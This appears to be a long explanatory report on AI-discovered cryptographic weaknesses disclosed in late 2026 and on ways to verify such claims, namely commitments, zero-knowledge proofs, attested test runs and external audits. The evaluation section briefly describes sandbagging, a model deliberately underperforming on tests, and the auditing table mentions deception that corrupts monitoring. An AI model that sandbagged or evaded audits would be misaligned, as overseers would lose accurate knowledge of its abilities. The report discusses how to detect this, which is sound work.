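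The group also did not promise that the standards would stay safe. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though three of the four papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalled asking in 2022 why the designers of the standards wouldn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense.

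This was an unusually good outcome for outsiders. Within about two weeks of seeing the draft, independent experts had replaced an alarming rumour with a precise public result, including an estimated cost and a list of open questions. Outsiders still have nothing comparable for the undisclosed weaknesses.

### The statements of 2 and 5 December

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some systems currently in use. It did not name the companies or the systems.

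The warning came two days after Anthropic's publication, so many readers connected the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* presented the lattice research as an example of the advances behind the warning. But a US official said the same day that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

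Readers could have suspected as much from the advice itself. The NSA was urging people to adopt a set of algorithms that includes lattice schemes, which it would be unlikely to do if it had just lost confidence in lattices. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that the investor Nic Carter had pointed out this tension on X. Carter suggested that either an AI company had found a faster way to attack the older schemes with ordinary computers, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result.

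The timing of the advisory may also have had a routine cause. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advisory came just ahead of that deadline. A reader on 2 December could therefore attribute some of the urgency to the deadline.

The companies' statement three days later settled who had made the discoveries but left most technical questions open.

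| Question | What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which schemes are affected? | Some of those that protect the internet, but not the US post-quantum standards |
| What kind of flaw is it? | A weakness in the mathematics, which has always been there |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Nothing |
| How much faster is it than known attacks? | Nothing |
| What would it cost to carry out? | Only that there is no immediate threat to the public |
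| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Only that they made their findings separately |
| What method did they use? | Withheld |
| When did they find it? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |

Of these missing details, the size of the speed-up matters most to outsiders trying to judge the danger. Breaking the 256-bit elliptic curves in common use currently takes roughly 2^128 steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A method a million times faster would still take about 11 million years. Cryptographers would consider that a major discovery, but it wouldn't yet put anyone's messages at risk. A method about 280 trillion times faster would take two weeks on the same machine. The companies could truthfully report "weaknesses" in either case.

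Outsiders have better grounds for believing that the weaknesses exist. Two competing companies reported them, and the US government referred to them publicly before either company did. The Record reported in early December that US officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is stronger evidence than another company's endorsement, because the agency employs specialists and has no AI model to sell. But the confirmation is not fully independent if the agency relied on what the US told it and did not repeat the work.

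Outsiders can also learn from the word "separately" in the companies' statement. If two companies found such weaknesses within a few months without sharing their work, a third probably could too. The companies hinted at this when they wrote that American labs were not the only ones doing research.

### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it joined the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in stating that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

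Both can be true, because the joint statement denies only a threat that is immediate as well as widespread. It would still be accurate if someone could attack a few systems today, or if nearly every system were likely to become vulnerable in ten years. On 5 December the companies went a little further and ruled out an immediate threat to the public. That still allows for a danger to a few valuable targets, such as military networks, which an attacker might spend a fortune to break into.

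The NSA was also writing for people whose secrets must last. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes its warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. A June memo from the White House budget office gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to replace the key-agreement schemes in their most important systems. If an agency uses an old scheme late in 2030 to send a file that must stay secret for 25 years, the scheme has to hold until 2055. A shopper's card number loses its value within a few years, so a weakness that became practical in 2040 would be a significant threat to the agency but hardly any to the shopper.

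Signatures are different, because forging one is useful only while someone still relies on it. But some devices can't easily stop relying on them. Many check the signature on each update to their *firmware*, the basic software built into the hardware, using an algorithm that may be hard to change for as long as the device lasts. An attacker who could forge those signatures could install malicious updates years after everyone else had moved to a newer algorithm, which helps explain why the NSA gave firmware priority.

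The wording of the government statements is therefore weak evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. Officials who wanted action without panic might have chosen the same words for a mild weakness or a fairly grave one. They would have been much less likely to choose them if anyone with a rented computer could already read bank traffic, because events would soon have proved them wrong. The companies' timetable also suggests that the danger wasn't immediate. If they had expected cheap attacks within weeks, they would probably have planned to finish moving their systems before the first half of 2027, unless they couldn't go any faster.

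### Working out the algorithm from other people's behaviour

Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly named the affected algorithm. Outsiders have tried to work it out, and everything they have concluded is inference.

Outsiders can start with the remedy, which is moving to post-quantum cryptography. That move mainly replaces public-key schemes, not the ciphers that encrypt most of the data once two parties share a key. If it fixes the weaknesses, they probably lie in the older public-key schemes. Nearly all of those rely on the difficulty of either factoring, as RSA does, or computing *discrete logarithms*, as elliptic-curve schemes do. Finding the secret number *d* behind Dual_EC is a discrete logarithm problem.

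The NSA's wording is weaker evidence about the type of attack. The agency listed the new threat "alongside" quantum computing, which suggests, but does not prove, that an attacker could use an ordinary computer.

The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to the news site Bloomingbit. If that is right, the most frightening rumour of November was false. But the findings could still weaken RSA without breaking it, and elliptic curves remain a likely candidate for the affected cryptography.

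Some cryptographers singled out P-256, a NIST-standardised curve that many websites use for signatures and key agreement. Then, on 3 December according to the timeline in the newsletter thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from it. Many people took the announcement as confirmation.

Google's and Mozilla's decisions to drop P-256 are weaker evidence than they look. Mozilla said it had no inside information, and if it was reacting to the same public clues as everyone else, its decision shows only that its engineers found those clues worrying. Google may have known more, but outsiders can't tell. Both companies also had a good reason to drop P-256 even if the secret findings had nothing to do with it, because the government had just told everyone to replace the old public-key schemes, and P-256 is one of the most widely used.

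Suppose, for illustration, a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that P-256 is affected. If Mozilla was equally likely to move whether or not P-256 was affected, its announcement leaves the estimate at 40%. Now suppose Google had a 90% chance of moving if P-256 was affected and a 50% chance if it was not. Google's announcement then raises the estimate to about 55%.

The details of the changes would be more informative. If a well-informed company dropped P-256 but kept other elliptic curves of similar strength, that would suggest a problem specific to P-256. If it replaced all its elliptic curves, the problem might affect the whole family, or the company might be following the government's advice.

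The November rumours also included elliptic curves. According to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, had heard of three possible breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a structured form of learning with errors. The Ring-LWE rumour was correct, although the breakthrough was only theoretical. This makes the elliptic-curve rumour only slightly more credible, because dozens of people had seen the lattice paper and could have talked about it, while presumably far fewer knew about the undisclosed weaknesses.

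### What the vagueness cost

Security teams were the first to suffer from the uncertainty, because boards demanded to know whether their organisations were safe and staff had almost no facts to give them. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, wrote that many people had gone into emergency mode, lost two nights' sleep and wasted money on consultants, CNN reported. Hours before Anthropic published the papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption.

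Investors were nervous too, and Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, whose owners prove their ownership with elliptic-curve signatures. The fall can't be blamed entirely on vagueness, since a precise announcement of a flaw in elliptic curves might have pushed the price down further. Investors in schemes that the findings do not affect had more reason to complain about the vagueness, because they had no way of knowing that they were safe.

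Critics directed most of their anger at Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, publicly assured people on 30 November that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they work today. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi then asked why it had fallen to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat.

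Anthropic had a reasonable case for letting experts see the draft first. The experts needed time to check whether a better version of the attack might threaten real systems, and they spent part of the two weeks doing so. That doesn't explain why the company said nothing about the rumours between 25 and 30 November.

Anthropic may have been unable to issue a full denial. If it already knew about the undisclosed weaknesses, it could not honestly have said it had found nothing wrong with the cryptography in use. Denying only the rumour about RSA would have drawn attention to elliptic curves. OpenAI faced a similar problem on 4 December, when its research chief Mark Chen denied a joke rumour that the company had proved ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can. Each time a company denies one rumour, its silence about the others looks more like confirmation.

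But Anthropic could have made a narrower statement, saying that the paper in circulation concerned lattices, relied on an impossibly large quantum computation and had no bearing on RSA. All of that was true, and saying it would have revealed nothing about any other finding. James Lyne, who heads the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity research and training organisation, told CNN he wished the AI companies had been quicker to rebut claims that encryption was dead. He thought the government's later, carefully worded warning showed how such disclosures should work.

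After the lattice papers turned out to be harmless for now, some people concluded that the rumours had been baseless. That was wrong, according to thezvi, because the NSA warned about a different discovery two days later. Organisations that had just stood down their emergency teams then had to decide whether to take a second alarm seriously.

The warnings were vague, but they got people to act without needing to see an attack. Eight large technology companies publicly backed the government's advice, and Google and Mozilla changed their plans within days. The Block reported that even before any official statement, the Ethereum Foundation had doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing.

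A warning without details is most useful when the same remedy covers every possibility. An organisation that replaces RSA and elliptic curves with a hybrid scheme protects itself whichever of the two is weaker. The missing details matter more to organisations that can't replace everything at once. In The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warns that operators of critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. A hospital with money to upgrade only half its equipment in 2027 would need to know whether to start with the devices that use RSA or those that use elliptic curves, and as of 6 December 2026 it could only infer the answer.

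## Can a capability be proved without revealing the dangerous part?

Cryptographers have methods for proving that someone knows something without revealing what they know, and a developer with a dangerous finding can use them. Each method proves a narrow statement, usually narrower than what the developer announced.

### Hash commitments

A *hash function* turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. To make a hash commitment, an author publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can then check that the document produces the same string. The commitment is *binding* if the author cannot later produce a different document that matches. It is *hiding* if nobody can work out the document from the string.

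The hash function makes the commitment binding. To cheat, an author would need two documents with the same hash, perhaps one describing a flaw in Windows and another a flaw in Linux. The hashes Anthropic published in April 2026 are 224 bits long, so finding any matching pair would take roughly 2^112 attempts, far more than anyone can make.

A hash also hides a document only if the document is hard to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Suppose the secret is the title of a paper, and an outsider knows all but ten of the words and has four plausible candidates for each. That leaves 4^10, or about a million, possible titles. At a million hashes a second, the outsider can test them all in about a second.

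To prevent this, the author can add a *salt*, a long random number, to the document before hashing it and keep the salt secret until the reveal. With a 128-bit salt, the outsider would have to try up to 2^128 salts for each guessed title, which would take about 10^25 years at the same speed, so they could not confirm even a correct guess.

On 29 November, the day before Anthropic published the lattice papers, someone who knew the main paper's title posted an unsalted hash of it. According to thezvi, the title was known by 7:10 the next morning. The security researcher Michael DeBono had used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess titles until one matched the hash.

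Sources disagree about who posted the hash. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), which recomputed the hash and confirmed the match, attributes it to Nadim Kobeissi. Aaronson attributes it to Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, and links to the post on Hoskinson's account. Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026) quotes a later version of Aaronson's text, which describes Hoskinson differently but still credits him. The link is the best evidence, so Hoskinson almost certainly posted it. Kobeissi may have passed the hash on, which would explain The Block's wording.

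The leak did little harm because Anthropic was about to publish anyway. The same mistake with the undisclosed weaknesses reported in December could be serious. Part of that secret is the name of an algorithm, and an outsider could hash the name of every algorithm in common use in well under a second.

Anthropic's commitments for Mythos Preview are much harder to guess, because each one covers a whole report or a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues published 15 of them in a post in April, for findings that included browser exploits and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. On 17 July all 15 were still only hashes, even though one covered a flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement. This does not show that Anthropic broke its promise, because the limit of 90 plus 45 days runs from the day it reported each flaw. The post does not give those days, so outsiders can't tell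 whether Anthropic had reported every flaw by 7 April. If it had, the last reveal would have been due by 20 August.

Anthropic has since built a much larger public ledger. On 2 November, its dashboard listed 7,349 commitments and public advisories for about 98 distinct findings, so Anthropic had opened at least that many commitments, a little over 1% of the total. The real number may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory. To check an opened entry, a reader downloads and hashes a file containing the description, the steps for reproducing the flaw and a fingerprint of the exploit. Anthropic lists no separate salt in the file, but someone trying to guess the contents would have to reproduce all of that text exactly.

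Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even after withdrawing the finding. Without such a rule, a developer could commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. The ledger's dates are less useful, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saw the hash.

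An opened commitment proves that its author had a certain document by a certain date, but not that the contents are true or that a model produced them. Outsiders can test an exploit once they have it, but people act on announcements long before then. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) reports that rumours about encryption drove Anthropic's shares up nearly 16% on 30 November.

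### Public challenges

A developer can prove an ability immediately by solving a problem that someone else has set. For RSA, an outsider multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. If the developer sends back the primes, it has shown that it can factor a number of that size, and the answer reveals nothing about the method. For a signature scheme, the outsider creates a new key and asks for a forged signature on a message that includes the day's date.

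Whoever sets such a challenge knows the answer and could leak it. Elliptic curves let the setter pose a challenge without knowing the answer. The setter derives a point *P* from a public phrase, such as a newspaper headline, and asks for the number *d* that satisfies *P* = *dQ*. Nobody knows *d* in advance, so the only way to get it is to solve the problem.

People can read too much into a solved challenge. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that Steve Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA key. When Weis posted the link to the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November, onlookers assumed that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048. But with the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

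An attack can also be real but require too much computation to carry out. A developer that could attack 256-bit elliptic curves a million times faster than known methods still could not solve a full-size challenge, but it could offer to solve a smaller one. If it took a day to solve a problem that would take known methods about 2,700 years on the same computers, that would be strong evidence of a million-fold speed-up.

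This works only if the new method also applies to smaller curves. If the weakness comes from a peculiarity of one curve, there may be no smaller version to test. A public challenge also reveals which scheme the developer can attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to disclose that in December.

### HAWK and reduced-round AES

An attack is much easier to check when people can run it, as two attacks that Anthropic published in full in July 2026 show. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found both. Each cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices, and neither threatens any system in use.

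The first attack weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. A researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography supervised the model, which took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack. At the smallest key size, a weakened version that HAWK's designers provided as a challenge, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack code recovers the challenge key within a few hours, so a sceptic can check the result by running it. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

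The other result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Nobody can run the attack, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

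The model found the AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject first, so specialists might have been quicker, but even specialists would have had to follow the argument step by step. A later attack on a reduced version of another cipher, LEA, recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was already much more confident in that attack, although it had not finished studying the result.

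The HAWK attack was also the more important of the two. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and doubling its key size to restore the lost security would remove most of that advantage, so NIST will probably not standardise it. The AES attack is a modest improvement on work from 2013. Nobody can run the old attack or the new one, so it isn't certain that the theoretical saving would hold in practice.

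If Anthropic had needed to keep the HAWK attack secret, it could still have proved the capability by recovering keys that HAWK's designers had generated. It had no such option for AES, where it would have had to show people the argument to convince them.

### Machine-checked proofs

In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step, so readers need to understand only the theorem. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it, although no human had read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

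The formal theorem still has to match the claim that people care about. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released in October, or 13%, did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. The checker worked correctly in those cases, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so a person has to compare that statement with the paper.

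Sometimes a theorem is correct but doesn't settle what the public wants to know. Anthropic published Lean versions of its main lattice results, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes, so a reader can be sure that the new quantum algorithm is faster on large enough problems. But the public wanted to know whether its encryption was safe, and for that it had to rely on the review group's estimate of how much computation the attack would need at real key sizes. For the AES attack, the claimed speed-up ranges from 200 to 800 depending on how running time is measured. A proof checker could verify a count of operations, but people would still have to decide which operations to count.

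Some effective attacks have no proof that others could check. The estimated running time of the best published method for factoring large numbers rests on unproved assumptions, and experts trust the estimate mainly because the method has worked many times. A developer with a new attack of this kind could demonstrate it but might not be able to prove how fast it is.

A machine-checked proof also doesn't keep the method secret, since anyone who can run the checker can read the proof. A developer needs another technique to let outsiders check the result without seeing the method.

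### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The two points in Dual_EC, the NSA-backed random number generator, provide a compact example. Suppose someone claims to know the secret number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can prove it in repeated rounds:

- The prover picks a new random number *r* and sends the checker the point *R* = *rQ*.
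- The checker tosses a coin.
- On heads, the prover reveals *r*, and the checker confirms that *rQ* equals *R*.
- On tails, the prover reveals *r* + *d*, and the checker confirms that (*r* + *d*)*Q* equals *R* + *P*.

An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who could give both answers could subtract one from the other and find *d*. An impostor has a one-in-two chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. The checker learns nothing about *d*, because in each round it sees only *r* or *r* + *d*, and either one alone looks like a random number. The prover can also replace the coin with a hash of its own messages, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later.

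Cryptographers can prove much more complicated statements in a similar way, including that a public program does something forbidden when given a certain secret input. This works well for software vulnerabilities. The prover and checker agree on the exact program and on what counts as a breach, such as writing outside the memory the program is allowed to use. The proof then shows that the prover has an input that causes one. Teams funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, demonstrated such proofs on small programs around 2021. Larger programs are harder because the proof has to account for every step the processor takes.

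Such a proof does not show that the flaw matters, because the agreed version may lack defences that real users have switched on, or the breach may only crash the program. The proof also reveals to attackers which program to examine, and an outsider guessed Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw from a hint of that kind.

Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a dangerous finding in March 2026. Its researchers estimated that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit elliptic curve used by Bitcoin with at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million *Toffoli gates*, a resource-intensive basic operation. They withheld the *circuits*, the exact sequences of operations, because publishing them would give a blueprint to anyone who later acquired a large enough quantum computer, as Symbolic Software (2026) explained. Google also did not want to publish the estimates without support. Google Research's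 *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argued that unsubstantiated estimates can themselves be an attack on a cryptocurrency, because its value depends on public confidence.

Google wrote a program that ran its secret circuit on sample inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. It then used Succinct's SP1 system to prove in zero knowledge that the program had run correctly. According to zabuqasem's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the program used 9,024 inputs. If the inputs were effectively random, a circuit that got one in 1,000 wrong would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of passing. A circuit that got one in 100,000 wrong would probably have passed, but errors that rare would make little difference to an attacker.

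The circuit performs one addition of points on the curve, a step the full attack repeats many times. Google also concluded that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes. That figure depends on how fast future hardware will run, so a proof about a circuit can't confirm it.

In the NIST forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Marin Ivezic wrote that for this type of claim the proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review. Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure, even though the company did not have a better circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company exploited several bugs in Google's program. Until Google fixed them, someone with no circuit could have produced an equally convincing proof. The bugs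 did not affect Google's scientific claims.

Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes earlier flaws in SP1 itself that might have let a dishonest prover create invalid proofs. Succinct fixed them before disclosing them. Ivezic's argument is still sound in principle, since a simulation can catch circuit errors that a tired reviewer would miss. But readers of a zero-knowledge proof have to trust the software behind it, so somebody has to review that software before the proof deserves much weight. Trail of Bits could review Google's program because it was public.

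Google's secret did not last long either. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, wrote that they had not expected the proofs to survive the year. Circuits for attacking elliptic curves share components such as adders and multipliers with many other quantum circuits, so anyone who publishes a better multiplier also makes the secret circuits easier to reconstruct. By June other researchers had reproduced and improved the circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Their work gave outsiders better confirmation than the proof had, but it also ended the protection after about two months. The proof may have hastened this by showing competitors that the target was achievable.

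### Attested test runs

The techniques described so far work for a finding that a developer can write down, such as an exploit or a circuit. If the claim is about a model, the developer can run a test on secure hardware and publish a certificate of the result.

Some processors contain an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter while it is running. The manufacturer installs a signing key there. The processor hashes the test program, the model and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that links those hashes to the score. Outsiders can then check the signature to confirm that the model with that hash got that score, without seeing the model. Cloud companies already rent out such machines, mainly to customers with confidential data.

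This kind of attestation could have prevented the confusion over which checkpoint of Mythos Preview the UK's AI Security Institute had tested. If each result had included the model's hash, readers could have seen that there were two versions.

Outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer and the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. A dishonest developer could also mislead outsiders without breaking the chip, by running the test many times and publishing only the best result. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30. To rule this out, a developer would have to announce the number of runs in advance and publish a certificate for each.

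Even a complete set of honest certificates would not show what a model can do against real systems. An attested run could prove Mythos Preview's score on the ExploitGym benchmark beyond reasonable doubt, but a bank's security team would still not know whether the model could get into its network.

### Matching the technique to the claim

| Technique | Claim it suits | What it leaves open | Use for the December findings |
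|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash commitment | The developer had a document by a certain date | Whether the document is correct, and who or what wrote it | Available immediately |
| Public challenge | The developer can break keys of a certain size | The method, and whether larger keys are at risk | Only if the attack can run at some useful size; names the scheme |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer has something that passes a stated test | Whether the test resembles real conditions | Could hide which scheme is affected |
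| Machine-checked proof | A stated theorem is true | Whether the theorem matches the announcement | Only if a suitable theorem exists; reveals the method unless combined with a zero-knowledge proof |
| Attested test run | A particular model or program produced a particular result | Whether the tasks were representative, and whether the developer hid other runs | Could show the attack working on keys that outsiders chose |

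OpenAI and Anthropic could have published salted commitments to their December findings at almost no risk. The commitments would have revealed nothing at the time, but opening them later would show what each company knew by 5 December. This would help settle whether they had found the same weakness and whether they had described it fairly in their statement.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the companies could have given readers more evidence straight away. Suppose cryptographers had published a set of challenges, one for RSA and one for each of several elliptic curves, each too hard to solve with known methods. The companies could have proved that they had solved at least one without revealing which. The public would then have known that the weakness was real, and attackers would have learned little beyond what was already in the announcement. But this works only if the companies can run the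 attack, and their assurance that there was no immediate threat suggests that they may be unable to run it at full size. Preparing suitable smaller challenges would also have taken time, and the companies might have had to help choose them, which could have given clues about the affected scheme.

These techniques work least well for claims about a model's general ability. In April Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user asked it to. Opening all 15 of the April commitments would show that the company had those reports and exploits, but not how many attempts had failed, what the failures cost or how much people had helped the model. An attested run comes closest to showing these things, provided that someone other than the developer picks the tasks and the developer has to publish every result, including failures.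 Whoever picks the tasks must still judge which ones resemble a real attacker's work, because no proof can settle that.

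## What can independent evaluators and auditors establish?

An experienced outside evaluator can choose tasks that resemble a real attack and test the model on them. An auditor also examines the developer's claims and practices, often using records that the public can't see. Both depend on what the developer shows them, how long it gives them and what it lets them publish.

### Matching access to claims

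*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and it may switch off the *classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. An evaluator who gets neither, like a Fable 5 customer, cannot tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

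*Grey-box* access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only answers needs thousands of queries to discover this, while one who sees the probabilities can see it immediately. Grey-box evaluators can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. *White-box* access lets evaluators inspect and alter all the model's internal calculations. This could help expose *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a leading company's closed model.

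Evaluators also need information about how the developer trained and tested the model. At the lowest of the paper's three access levels, the developer might only state whether its own results conflicted with the evaluator's. At the highest, it would share full internal reports and transcripts.

| What the outsider gets | What it adds | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Results under ordinary conditions | The capability exists, but only if the model succeeds |
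| Queries to versions without safeguards | A fairer test of ability | The capability exists, and it exceeds that of earlier models if the evaluator can run those too |
| Internals and further training | A better estimate of the upper limit | The same two claims, with less risk of missing a hidden ability |
| Training, test and decision records | Failures, costs, human help and the company's reasons | The capability matters in practice, and part of the case for withholding |

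Deeper access to a model does little to show whether a capability matters in practice. The UK institute's simulated networks lacked defenders, so even full access to Mythos Preview's internals would not have shown how well the model could attack defended networks. The developer's records can be more useful. For example, an auditor who saw how Anthropic allocated its computing power could have checked the suggestion that a shortage contributed to its decision to withhold the model. But no record could show how soon rivals would catch up.

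Most proposals for outside testing are meant to catch a developer that understates danger, but a developer that withholds a model may gain by overstating it. This makes one part of the evaluator's job easier, since a single working exploit shows that the capability exists. To catch exaggeration, the evaluator mainly needs records of failed attempts, the costs, and a fair comparison with other tools.

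### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that private auditors check leading AI companies' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. Some of the authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

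One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Companies keep many versions of their models, some with fewer safeguards, so even an accurate audit of the best-known product can lead to wrong conclusions about the company. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement. An audit limited to public products would have missed the model during that time.

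The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor has accepted without checking. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
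|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some documents and interviews | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible already |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, samples of test logs, records of decisions | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
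| AAL-3 | Years; full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

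The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An audit would have to reach AAL-2 to establish much about an announcement like Anthropic's, because an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, looks for selective reporting and interviews staff about how they really make decisions.

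An AAL-2 audit would cost around $1 million, about 1% of the usage credits that Anthropic offered its partners in April, so the fee is a poor reason to refuse one. Delay is a better reason, because a three-month audit that began on the day of the April announcement would have ended after Fable 5 went on sale. A company could avoid the delay by starting the audit while it was still testing the model internally.

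Brundage and colleagues admit that much of what they propose does not exist yet. No generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for an auditor to apply, and once such criteria exist, companies may work to satisfy them without becoming safer. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of those people own shares in AI companies. Auditors might turn down the riskiest models for fear of being sued for far more than their fees. If audits stay voluntary, only careful companies will pay for them.

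At the higher levels, auditors also have to know that the company has shown them everything, which is extremely hard when an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposal is for governments to back an independent body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a US board already does for the auditors of public companies.

### What a published evaluation should contain

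The public will usually see only a report of an evaluation. To weigh it, a reader needs to know:

- the tasks, and whether a few easy ones produced most of the successes
- the number of attempts at each task, and what counted as a success
- the budget in money, time or tokens
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- how much people helped
- how earlier models and existing tools did under the same conditions
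- the failures, including false positives.

Anthropic's April publications on Mythos Preview covered much of this list but left out a false-positive rate and a comparison with existing security tools, the two things critics most wanted.

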